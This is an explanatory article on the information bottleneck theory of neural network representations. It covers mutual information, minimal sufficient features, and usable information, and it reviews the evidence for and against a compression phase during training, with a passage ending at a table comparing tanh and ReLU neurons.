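# The information bottleneck account of what trained neural networks keep in their features, and how far it has been tested

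## What it means for a feature to be complete and discriminative

The information bottleneck principle is a proposal about what makes an internal representation of data good in any system that predicts one thing from another. For a system that predicts an animal's name from a photograph, a good representation, according to the principle, keeps everything in the photograph that helps to predict the name and drops the rest. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) stated the idea for signals in general. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) extended it to deep neural networks, and later work claimed that ordinary training produces such representations by itself.

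A deep neural network computes its answer in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A layer's activations for a given input are its representation of that input, or its features. Below, X is the input, Y is the correct label and T is the representation.

The information bottleneck literature usually uses the terms "sufficient", "minimal" and "separable" rather than "complete" and "discriminative". A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input contains about the label, and minimal if it keeps no more information about the input than sufficiency requires. Its classes are separable if a simple classifier can tell them apart. "Discriminative" corresponds to "separable". "Complete" is ambiguous because it can mean either that the features are sufficient or that the whole input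 can be reconstructed from them. Features that are complete in the second sense cannot be minimal if the input contains information that is not needed to predict the label.

### Entropy and mutual information

The principle uses two quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If X has n equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ n, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value when each answer halves the possibilities.

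Suppose a dataset has sixteen equally likely photographs, four each of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Each class has two daytime scenes and two night scenes. The entropy of the photograph X is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the entropy of its class Y is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the class leaves four equally likely photographs, so the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains given Y, is 2 bits.

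Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Knowing the class lowers the uncertainty about the photograph from 4 bits to 2, and knowing the photograph lowers the uncertainty about the class from 2 bits to 0. Both reductions equal the mutual information, I(X;Y) = 2 bits.

The same measure applies to a representation T, where I(X;T) measures how finely T sorts the inputs. Tishby and colleagues interpret 2^I(X;T) as the average number of groups into which T divides them. The running example is four ways of sorting the photographs.

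- Keeping the exact photograph makes sixteen groups of one, so I(X;T) = 4 bits.
- Keeping half-classes, such as "cat by day" and "cat by night", makes eight groups of two, so I(X;T) = 3 bits.
- Keeping only the class makes four groups of four, so I(X;T) = 2 bits.
- Merging the classes in pairs, into animals and vehicles, makes two groups of eight, so I(X;T) = 1 bit.

I(T;Y), the information the representation holds about the label, is 2 bits for all of these except the last. "Animal" could mean either a cat or a dog, so its I(T;Y) is only 1 bit.

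A network computes T from X without access to the true label. The three variables therefore form a chain, Y–X–T, in which T depends on Y only through X. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Computation cannot add information about the label that was not in the input. The rule applies again at every layer, since each layer works only on the output of the one before. As Tishby and Zaslavsky point out, label information lost in one layer cannot come back in a later one. If some layer gives cats and dogs identical activations, nothing after it can separate them. (Some networks have connections that skip over layers, which breaks the chain from layer to layer. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, note that whole blocks of such a network still form one.)

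### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation is sufficient for the label when the data processing inequality holds with equality:

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines sufficiency by an equivalent condition, I(X;Y|T) = 0, which means that once T is known, X gives no further information about the label. In the example, the exact photograph, the half-class and the class are all sufficient, but the animal-or-vehicle representation is not.

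Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) observe in their tutorial, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, that T = X always meets it, which is why minimality is also defined. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation. The class meets this condition, since it can be computed from the half-class or from the photograph, but the half-class does not, because the class does not determine whether the scene is by day or by night. Equivalently, the minimal sufficient representations are those with the smallest I(X;T) among all sufficient ones, which here is 2 bits.

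Exact sufficiency is often too strict for real data, where keeping the last bit of label information may require keeping a great deal more detail about the input. The information bottleneck relaxes this requirement by allowing a feature to lose some label information in exchange for keeping less of that detail.

### The 1999 objective

Tishby and colleagues proposed to choose the representation that minimizes

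I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The user chooses the number β, and one bit about the label offsets β bits about the input. At β = 0, label information has no weight, and the best choice is to send every input to the same point. As β grows, finer distinctions between inputs become worth keeping, as long as they carry some information about the label.

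With β = 1.5 the example gives these scores, where lower is better:

| Representation | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − 1.5 × I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact photograph | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Half-class | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Class | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The class map has the lowest score in the table, and *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) gives an argument that no other representation can score lower, including ones that involve chance. T can hold no more information about the label than about the input, so I(X;T) is at least I(T;Y), and the score is at least −(β − 1) × I(T;Y). Since I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), for β above 1 the score cannot fall below −(β − 1) × H(Y). With β = 1.5 and H(Y) = 2, this lower bound is −1, which is the class map's score.

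Whenever each input has one correct label, the class map is optimal for every β above 1, not just 1.5. Below 1, the single point is optimal, and at exactly 1 the class map, the animal-or-vehicle map and the single point all tie at zero. (Kolchinsky and colleagues attach β to the other term, so their β is one divided by the β used here.) For such tasks, β is therefore less useful than it looks, because raising it past 1 switches the optimum abruptly from the single point to the class map instead of moving it smoothly from coarse representations to fine ones. Many standard classification datasets are of this kind, because each image occurs once and has one label.

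The same work also warns that a representation can be on the optimal trade-off curve without being interesting or useful. For example, a representation could report the true class half of the time, at random, and a blank otherwise. It would have I(X;T) = 1 and I(T;Y) = 1, the same values as the sensible division into animals and vehicles. This is optimal because no representation with 1 bit about the input can hold more than 1 bit about the label.

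Ambiguous labels make the trade more gradual. If some photographs could pass for either a cat or a dog, each has its own label probabilities p(y|x). The optimal representation then satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) × exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. An input is likely to go to a group whose label probabilities resemble its own, and a larger β makes the assignment stricter. The assignment does not depend on what the inputs look like, so a black cat in the dark and a white cat in the snow belong together if both are certainly cats.

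### Two meanings of "complete"

The class map keeps 2 of the 4 bits in the photograph. It is complete for the label, since I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) = 2 bits, but not for the input. Completeness for the input requires I(X;T) = H(X) = 4 bits, enough for a decoder to identify which of the sixteen photographs was the input. Only the first row of the table meets this requirement, and it has the worst score.

Under the information bottleneck principle, features should be complete for the label but keep no more information about the input than the label requires. Other theories of representation have a different goal. In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) want representations that are "correct and consistent", and argue that this requires a decoder as well as an encoder, so that the features can be checked against the data they came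 from. Features that meet this standard may still keep more information about the input than the bottleneck principle allows.

The conflict is easiest to see after splitting I(X;T) into two parts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, use a decomposition that in the present notation, with the classes themselves as the groups, reads

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y)

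The last term is the within-class surplus: what T still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the class. For the four representations the split is 4 = 2 + 2, 3 = 2 + 1, 2 = 2 + 0 and 1 = 1 + 0. Put into the 1999 objective, it turns the score into

I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y)

Any information a feature keeps about the input beyond the label worsens the information bottleneck objective. Information about the label improves the objective once β exceeds 1, so above that value the class map, which keeps only the label, is optimal.

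Zhang and colleagues use the split to criticize methods that limit only the total information. Sorting the photographs by animal or vehicle and also by day or night gives four groups of four, so I(X;T) = 2 bits, the same as for the class map, but one bit is about the lighting and only one is about the label. A 2-bit cap on the total would allow both representations. The second term of the objective does distinguish them, though with one β the user cannot set the penalty for surplus information and the reward for label information independently.

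Why drop the surplus at all? The usual answer concerns overfitting, the tendency of a classifier to rely on accidents of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. If most trucks in the training set happened to appear at night, a classifier could learn to treat darkness as a sign of a truck. Features without information about darkness rule this out. Achille and Soatto make the argument exact. They call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the input but carries no information about the label, as day and night do here. For a sufficient representation that depends on N only through the input,

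I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

The bound is 1 bit (3 − 2) for the half-class, which holds exactly that much information about the lighting, and zero for the class map. They show that when the label is a function of the input, a sufficient representation contains no information about any nuisance if and only if it is minimal.

That result concerns what features contain and does not establish that a classifier needs minimal features to work well on new data. Invertible neural networks give some reason to doubt that it does. They are built to keep all the information in their input and still perform strongly, as *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) points out.

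Minimality also has a drawback, because what counts as surplus depends on the label. Tishby and colleagues give the example of recorded speech, where the relevant information is the words for a system that transcribes it and the voice for one that identifies speakers. Similarly, if the label is later changed to whether the photographs show day or night, the class map holds 0 bits about it, while the supposedly wasteful half-class map holds the complete answer.

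### Why label information does not measure discrimination

I(T;Y) cannot measure how discriminative features are. By the data processing inequality, no layer contains more information about the label than the input pixels do, yet we would not call raw pixels discriminative features.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the example of a photograph of the savannah. The photograph holds at most one bit of information about whether a lion is present, and passing it through a network can only preserve or reduce that information. Yet they found that simple classifiers generally do better on the features of deeper layers. The label becomes easier to read out with depth, even though the features hold no more information about it.

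Mutual information doesn't measure how convenient a feature is to use, because it depends only on which inputs share a value of T, not on what the values are. Suppose T gives each of the sixteen photographs its own number from 1 to 16. In a sorted numbering, the cats are 1 to 4, the dogs 5 to 8, the cars 9 to 12 and the trucks 13 to 16, so three cuts along the line separate the classes. In an interleaved numbering, the order is cat, dog, car, truck, cat, dog, car, truck and so on, so separating them takes fifteen cuts. Both numberings have I(X;T) = 4 and I(T;Y) = 2, so the 1999 objective has the same value for both at every β.

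A representation can be both sufficient and minimal without being discriminative. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) construct two small networks for a two-class task. The two networks' outputs contain equal information about the input and fully determine the label, but one network's output gives the class with a single threshold at 1/2, while the other's needs a more complicated rule. Amjad and Geiger want a representation for classification to have four properties: label information, compression, a simple decision rule, and robustness, meaning that a little noise in the input should not change the features much. For networks without built-in randomness, the bottleneck objective accounts for only the first two.

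### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds the missing limit on how much computation a reader of the features can use. The paper starts with the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader with limited computation can learn almost nothing about those plans from it.

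Their definition begins with a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and its loss on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it has T. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach with no input at all. The usable information is the difference:

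I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

V must include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because Y can be easy to predict from T even when T is hard to predict from Y.

The mutual information is 2 bits for both numberings of the photographs, but the usable information can differ. Suppose V consists of predictors that may make one cut along the line and assign one set of label probabilities to each side. Without any input, the best loss is 2 bits. In the sorted numbering, a cut in the middle separates the animals from the vehicles. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. In the interleaved numbering, a cut in the middle gives no information, since both sides contain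 every class equally often. The best cut splits off two photographs at one end of the line and yields about 0.14 bits.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Renumbering the photographs from interleaved to sorted raises it from 0.14 bits to 1, just as decryption raises the usable information in a coded message. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. The wording in *Data Checklist* (2024) is more careful. A feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use, so the inequality, which applies to mutual information, still holds. On this account, a network that turns pixels into good features does real work by rearranging information the pixels already contain.

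Dubois and colleagues rebuilt the bottleneck on this basis. They call a representation sufficient relative to V if it carries the most usable information possible about the label, meaning that some predictor in V can reach the best achievable loss. They call it minimal relative to V if no predictor in V can tell apart two inputs with the same label. If V includes every predictor and each input has one correct label, these definitions reduce to the ordinary minimal sufficient representations, so the original principle is a special case.

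A drawback of the new notion is that whether features are discriminative depends on the choice of V. For example, a small neural network can easily separate classes whose features form concentric rings, but a linear classifier cannot. For the features of a trained classifier, linear classifiers are a natural choice of V because the final step of such a network is usually itself a linear classifier.

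## The claim that training compresses features by itself, and the experiment behind it

The 1999 objective ranks representations of any signal. Tishby and Zaslavsky applied it to neural networks in 2015 by treating each layer as a representation of the input. Each layer then has its own I(X;T) and I(T;Y), which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates on a plot called the information plane.

The best possible representations form a curve on this plot. For each amount of information about the input, the curve gives the most label information a representation can hold. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed judging a layer by its distance from this curve. Neither coordinate can rise from one layer to the next, by the data processing inequality, so the layers form a path that starts with the input at the upper right and moves left and possibly down. A network that sorted the sixteen photographs first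 into half-classes and then into classes would go from (4, 2) to (3, 2) to (2, 2), losing surplus detail at each step but no label information.

Their reason for wanting compression was generalization, meaning performance on new data from the same source. A network learns from a finite sample of n examples, so the label information that its features have on the sample may differ from the true value. An earlier bound by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby limits this error to the order of

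K × (number of classes) / √n

where K is the number of distinct values that the representation can take. Tishby and Zaslavsky put K at about 2^I(X;T). Each additional bit about the input then doubles the possible error, and it takes four times as many examples to bring the error back down. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalization, but the bound does not establish this. It is a guarantee for the worst case. When I(X;T) is large the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful, yet the features may still work well on new data.

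In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the information bottleneck as a standard for judging networks, and the path they drew for a typical network was hypothetical. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum, and they hoped for new methods that would get closer. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that ordinary training already came very close to the optimum.

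### The task, the networks and the binning

Computing mutual information exactly requires knowing the probability of every input and label, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby invented a small task. Each input is a pattern of 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. All 2^12 = 4,096 patterns are equally likely, so H(X) is 12 bits. The label depends on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere is rotated. The patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another, and knowing the group is enough to predict the label as well as possible. Identifying the group takes at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

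The rule compares the property with a threshold, chosen so that the two classes are about equally common. A little randomness near the threshold makes the label slightly uncertain, which leaves I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. The randomness is included because, if the input fixed the label completely, I(X;Y) would equal H(Y) whether the rule was simple or complicated. With noise, the label probabilities depend on how far a pattern lies from the boundary between the classes.

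The networks had up to seven hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Every neuron received input from all neurons in the layer before and applied the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the loss changes with each weight) and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measured only how well the network predicted the labels, and no term in it rewarded compression.

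To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used binning. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and replaced each neuron's activation with the number of its interval. The list of interval numbers for a whole layer served as the value of T. Each possible list corresponds to one cell in the layer's space, so a layer with two neurons has 900 cells. They then ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how many fell into each cell.

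The same pattern always gives the same activations, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the cell a pattern falls in. It is 12 bits if every pattern has its own cell, and 4 bits if the patterns spread evenly over 16 cells. Compression in this experiment therefore means that more patterns come to share a cell. Different patterns almost always have at least slightly different activations, so without binning I(X;T) would stay at 12 bits throughout training (for continuous inputs it would generally be infinite). The network itself does no rounding, and the experimenter chooses the width of the intervals.

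The counts included patterns outside the training sample, so I(T;Y) also reflects performance on new patterns. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated each run 50 times with different initial weights and different training samples.

### Two phases

Before training, when the weights were random, the networks' deeper layers held little label information. I(T;Y) rose during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set). This fitting phase is expected because features with more label information allow a lower loss. I(X;T) then fell over thousands of epochs, in what is called the compression phase. When the training set contained 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) mostly kept rising during this phase. The 50 networks followed similar paths across the information plane and finished near the same points.

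Nothing in the loss favored the fall in I(X;T), and shrinking weights could not explain it, because the weights' overall size grew considerably during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the cause in the gradients. For each layer, they compared the average gradient with its variation from batch to batch. Up to about epoch 350, the average was much larger than the variation, so most batches moved the weights in the same direction. After that, the variation was much larger, and the weights moved almost at random. They called these stages drift and diffusion, and the change between them came at the same epoch as the bend in the layers' paths.

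Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), added a comparison across batch sizes. The later the gradients changed, the later compression started, and the relation was roughly linear. This would be expected if gradient noise caused compression, but also if the gradient change and compression both began when the training error leveled off, so the timing alone cannot show whether noise is the cause. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise, is a more direct test.

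The 2017 paper reports the same two phases for one other artificial task, whose rule has no rotational symmetry. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the change in the gradients but did not measure the information. They argued that the change was enough for compression to occur, but this assumes that the change causes compression, which is the claim that needs testing.

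### How close the layers came to the optimal curve

Because the task was small, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could also compute the optimal curve. After training, five layers lay very close to it. They also checked this with the equation for p(t|x) that an optimal representation must satisfy. For each layer, they put the trained network's label probabilities p(y|t) into the equation and looked for the β that gave an assignment of inputs to cells most similar to the layer's own. Every layer had a good match. The best β was smaller for deeper layers and agreed with the slope of the curve at the layer's position, which should equal 1/β.

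A layer can be close to the curve without having compressed anything. The input itself lies on the curve, at its far right end, because no representation can hold more label information than the input does. A layer that keeps all 12 bits is therefore also "optimal" in this sense. The first hidden layer, with 12 neurons, stayed near that end in the runs with several layers. The result is interesting because of the deeper layers, which keep little information about the input but nearly all the information about the label.

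From these findings Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that deep learning in effect finds approximately minimal sufficient representations. Such features would be complete for the label but not for the input. The information plane doesn't show whether they would also be discriminative, because renumbering the cells in any order leaves both coordinates unchanged.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 205 of them, the layers lost a significant amount of label information during the compression phase, although the fitting phase looked much the same as with more data. They attributed this overfitting largely to compression itself and noted that stopping training early could avoid it.

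This happens because the process is constrained by training error, not by information about the true labels. Features only have to keep whatever distinguishes the classes among the training examples. With 205 examples, two patterns with different labels can end up in the same cell without affecting the training error, as long as at least one of them is missing from the training set. With more examples, more details of the input matter. In runs with training sets from 3% to 85% of the patterns, larger sets led to more label information in the deeper layers and more information about the input in the middle layers.

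### The diffusion argument

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained compression by an argument from statistical physics, which goes as follows.

1. Once the training error is small, the average gradient is small too, and the differences between batches dominate the changes in the weights.
2. The weights then move like a particle in a liquid, in a random walk that the training error keeps within bounds.
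3. A standard equation for such processes, the Fokker–Planck equation, describes how the probability of each weight setting changes over time. In the long run, the distribution of the weights has the highest entropy that the limit on training error allows.
4. Maximizing the entropy of the weights also maximizes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when the features are known.
5. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) falls to the lowest value compatible with the training error.

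They used the same account to explain why depth helps. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns. With one hidden layer, I(T;Y) was still poor after 10,000 epochs, while with six the output held all the available label information within 400 epochs. In simple diffusion, entropy grows only with the logarithm of time, so the time needed to compress by an amount ΔI grows like exp(ΔI/D), where D is a constant that describes the speed of diffusion. Splitting the compression among layers therefore takes much less time. With D = 1, compressing by 6 units in one layer takes e⁶ ≈ 403 steps, whereas three layers that compress by 2 units each take 3 × e² ≈ 22 steps in total.

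Shwartz-Ziv's thesis reports a less dramatic drop, with training time falling roughly as the number of layers to the power 1.8. Faster training in deeper networks is weak evidence for diffusion anyway, because depth also changes which functions a network can easily learn. In the 2017 runs, each added layer was also two neurons narrower than the one before, so the networks differed in more than depth.

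### The objection to step 4

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, object to the step from the entropy of the weights to the uncertainty about the input. Even if the weights reach a distribution of maximum entropy, that distribution describes how the weights vary between training runs. H(X|T) measures how uncertain the input is, given the features, in a single network with fixed weights. There is no general reason why high entropy in the weights should make H(X|T) high.

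The sixteen photographs give a simple case where randomness across runs compresses nothing. Suppose that each training run numbers the photographs 1 to 16 in a random order, with every order equally likely, and that T is the number. Someone told "7" without knowing which run it came from learns nothing about the photograph. But within any one run, the number identifies the photograph exactly, so H(X|T) is 0 and I(X;T) is 4 bits, the highest possible value.

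The diffusion argument could still work if nearly all weight settings with low training error gave compressed features, because a random walk would then be very likely to end at a setting that does. But that condition is a substantial claim about neural networks, and it does not follow from the entropy of the weights. The 2017 paper deferred a rigorous analysis to later work.

A later chapter of the thesis, which Shwartz-Ziv wrote with Amichai Painsky and Tishby, offers a new derivation that treats the weights as fixed. It splits a layer's weights into w\*, their values at the end of the drift stage, and δw, the random change that has built up since. The next layer then receives the sum of two signals, one that passes through w\* and one that passes through δw. The derivation treats the second as noise that drowns out the first. For very wide layers, and if the activations within a layer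 are nearly independent and w\* and δw are nearly orthogonal, it arrives at the bound

I(T_next; T_previous) ≤ ½ Σ log₂(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i and λᵢ is the strength of the noise. The gradients hold λᵢ steady in directions that affect the loss, but λᵢ grows in the other directions as the weights diffuse. If Aᵢ is 1, increasing λᵢ from 0.1 to 10 reduces that direction's share of the bound from 1.73 bits to 0.07, so the network would lose mainly information that isn't needed to predict the label.

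Unlike the entropy argument, this version explains why compression might be selective, but it has a similar weakness. Once the weights are fixed, the signal that passes through δw is another function of the same input rather than noise, so it can hold information about that input. The bound therefore limits how much the next layer reveals about the part of the signal that passes through w\*, but not about the previous layer as a whole. If δw is treated as unknown, it does act as noise, but the uncertainty is then again about which run produced the network, so the objection by Saxe and colleagues still applies. The same chapter reports that the bound fell during the diffusion stage in a 32-layer image classifier, but this is a measurement of the bound rather than of I(X;T).

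### From information in the weights to information in the features

Achille and Soatto reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start with I(w;D), the information that the weights w hold about the training set D. A network can lower its training loss by learning regularities that hold in general or by memorizing the labels of individual examples. Learning the regularities requires a limited amount of information, however large the training set, while memorization requires more with every example. A limit on I(w;D) should therefore prevent memorization while still allowing the network to learn the regularities.

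They tested this by adding a penalty on the information in the weights, multiplied by a factor β. This β multiplies the penalty, unlike the β of the 1999 objective, which multiplies the reward. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the true labels with random ones, so that a network could fit them only by memorizing. In theory, memorizing a label reduces the total loss, including the penalty, only when β is below 1, and networks of several designs did switch from near-complete memorization to none close to that value. Fitting random labels took about 4.3 bits of weight information per image, a little more than the 3.3 bits needed to record one of ten classes. With the true labels, the network fitted the data without overfitting much over a wide range of β above 1.

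The link to features comes from noise in the weights. Achille and Soatto model each weight as a learned value multiplied by a random factor. The larger the variation in this factor, measured by α, the less information the weights can hold about the training set, and the less precisely the features can reflect the input. For a single layer without a nonlinearity, the information per feature lies between g(α) and g(α) plus a small constant, where

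g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α))

The result limits the sum of I(X;T) and a term for redundancy among the features, divided by the number of features. g is about 1.7 bits per feature at α = 0.1 and about 0.3 bits at α = 1. Less information in the weights thus means less information in the features. The proof does not rely on the weights having maximum entropy.

The result is much weaker for a network with many layers. The bound for a layer with n neurons is n × (g(α) + 1) in natural units, so it never falls below about 1.44 bits per neuron, however noisy the weights are. For a layer of 20 neurons, that minimum is 29 bits, while a label with ten classes needs only 3.3. The bound therefore does not show that the features are close to minimal, and Achille and Soatto point out that it need not be tight.

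An experiment by Achille and Soatto supports the claim more directly. They added ten small squares at random positions to images of handwritten digits and trained classifiers with different penalties on the weights. As the information in the weights fell, the estimated information in the features about the squares' positions also fell, while the information about the labels stayed constant. The estimate came from a second network trained to detect the squares' influence, and it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

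Those classifiers had both the penalty and the noise, which most networks lack. To extend the theory to ordinary training, Achille and Soatto argue that stochastic gradient descent implicitly limits the information in the weights. Part of their argument is that some variants of stochastic gradient descent favor flat minima, which are weight settings around which the loss changes little. At a flat minimum, one can store the weights with low precision without raising the loss much, so they need to hold little information. On this view, the compression phase reported in 2017 would be a by-product of the weights losing information.

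The features in this theory are random because the weights are random. A trained network normally runs with one fixed set of weights, so its features don't have this randomness. The theory limits the information that would remain in the features if the weights were disturbed as much as possible without raising the training loss too much. This quantity is meaningful, and Saxe and colleagues suggest that approaches of this kind may avoid the arbitrary choice of intervals in binning, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a different quantity.

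### When the input fixes the label

The optimal curve raises a further difficulty, whatever causes compression. The 2017 task had slightly noisy labels, but in most classification datasets each image has exactly one label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that in the second case the curve rises along the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) until I(T;Y) reaches H(Y), and is then flat. For the photographs, it runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and then horizontally to (4, 2).

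When the curve bends smoothly, each β selects the single point where the slope is 1/β. The straight part here has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the class map, the animal-or-vehicle map and a constant all tie at β = 1, and any other β selects one end of the line rather than a trade-off in between.

Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest squaring the information about the input, which in the present notation means minimizing

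I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y)

With β = 2, the animal-or-vehicle map has the best (lowest) score, 1 − 2 = −1, while the class map and the constant both score 0. With β = 5, the class map is best, at 4 − 10 = −6, and the animal-or-vehicle map scores −4. On handwritten digits, the original objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one cluster per digit, or a single cluster. The squared version also produced six clusters or three, depending on β. The groupings were not especially meaningful. One three-cluster solution put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

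The shape of the curve also limits how the layers of a single network can differ. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last layer must contain all the label information in the training set, and by the data processing inequality, so must every earlier layer. The layers can then differ only in I(X;T). This rules out the 2017 picture for such a network, because in that picture deeper layers lose some label information in exchange for more compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that this remains approximately true when the input nearly determines the label. The 2017 task was close to that case, since knowing the input pattern left only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label.

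Layers can still compress during training by moving left along the flat part of the curve, toward the corner. In the digit experiments, though, a network trained without any compression term did not reach the corner. Kolchinsky and colleagues found that its features held all the label information, but they held about 11.5 bits about the image when 3.3 would have been enough. Even a weak explicit penalty on I(X;T) brought the features to the corner.

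### Four separate claims

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby presented their findings as one theory, but it contains at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

1. Training has two phases, with a rise in I(T;Y) followed by a fall in I(X;T). The evidence from 2017 comes from small tanh networks and one method of binning, so the pattern has to appear with other networks and other measurements as well.
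2. Gradient noise causes the fall. If so, compression should disappear, or at least become much weaker, when training has no such noise.
3. Compression is the reason why networks generalize. This predicts that networks which do not compress will do worse on new data. The runs with 5% of the patterns already show that compression is not sufficient for generalization.
4. The layers of a trained network end up close to the optimal curve. This is the hardest claim to test on real data, because computing the curve requires the true probabilities of inputs and labels.

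## Repeated experiments with other activation functions, optimizers and tasks

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 experiment used one activation function, one optimizer and small artificial tasks. Saxe and colleagues repeated it with the original code and found the same two phases with tanh. They then changed one part at a time to test whether the two phases occur generally, whether gradient noise causes them, and whether networks need them to generalize.

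### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Tanh saturates on both sides, meaning its output levels off near 1 for large positive inputs and near −1 for large negative ones. Many modern networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x). ReLU is flat for negative inputs but grows without limit for positive ones.

Because ReLU has no upper limit, Saxe and colleagues trained the network first, then divided the range up to the largest activation reached during training into 100 equal intervals. In every ReLU layer, I(X;T) rose throughout training. Only the output layer compressed, and it used sigmoid neurons, which saturate on both sides like tanh. The ReLU network still did well on new patterns.

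To check whether the small task or the binning had caused the earlier result, they trained larger networks on the MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons. They estimated the information with a kernel density method, which assumes Gaussian noise is added to the activations and calculates how hard the noise would make it to tell different inputs apart. Again the tanh network compressed and the hidden layers of the ReLU network did not. The method required so much computation that they were limited to a single training run.

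On the original task they could average over 50 runs, and the kernel method gave the same contrast. They also tried softsign, x/(1+|x|), which saturates on both sides but more slowly than tanh, and found modest compression, while softplus, ln(1+eˣ), a smoothed ReLU, produced none. These results count against the claim that every network goes through a compression phase, and suggest that two-sided saturation caused the one in the 2017 experiment.

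### The calculation for one neuron

A model with a single hidden neuron shows how saturation can have this effect. The input X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron multiplies X by a weight w and applies the activation function f, giving the activation f(wX). T is the binned activation. For tanh, the bins are the same 30 intervals as in 2017, each 1/15 wide.

As before, the information about the input is the entropy of T:

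I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the activation lands in interval i. If the interval runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁ and f is increasing, the activation lands there when X lies between f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w and f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w. Therefore

pᵢ = Φ(f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w)

where Φ(z) is the probability that X is below z.

The top interval for tanh, for example, starts at 14/15, and tanh reaches that value when wX is 1.68. With w = 1, X must exceed 1.68, which happens 4.6% of the time. With w = 10, X only has to exceed 0.168, which happens 43% of the time. The bottom interval is just as likely by symmetry, so at w = 10, 87% of outputs fall in the two end intervals.

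The formula gives these values in bits, with intervals 1/15 wide for both functions and as many of them as ReLU needs:

| Weight w | I(X;T) for tanh | I(X;T) for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

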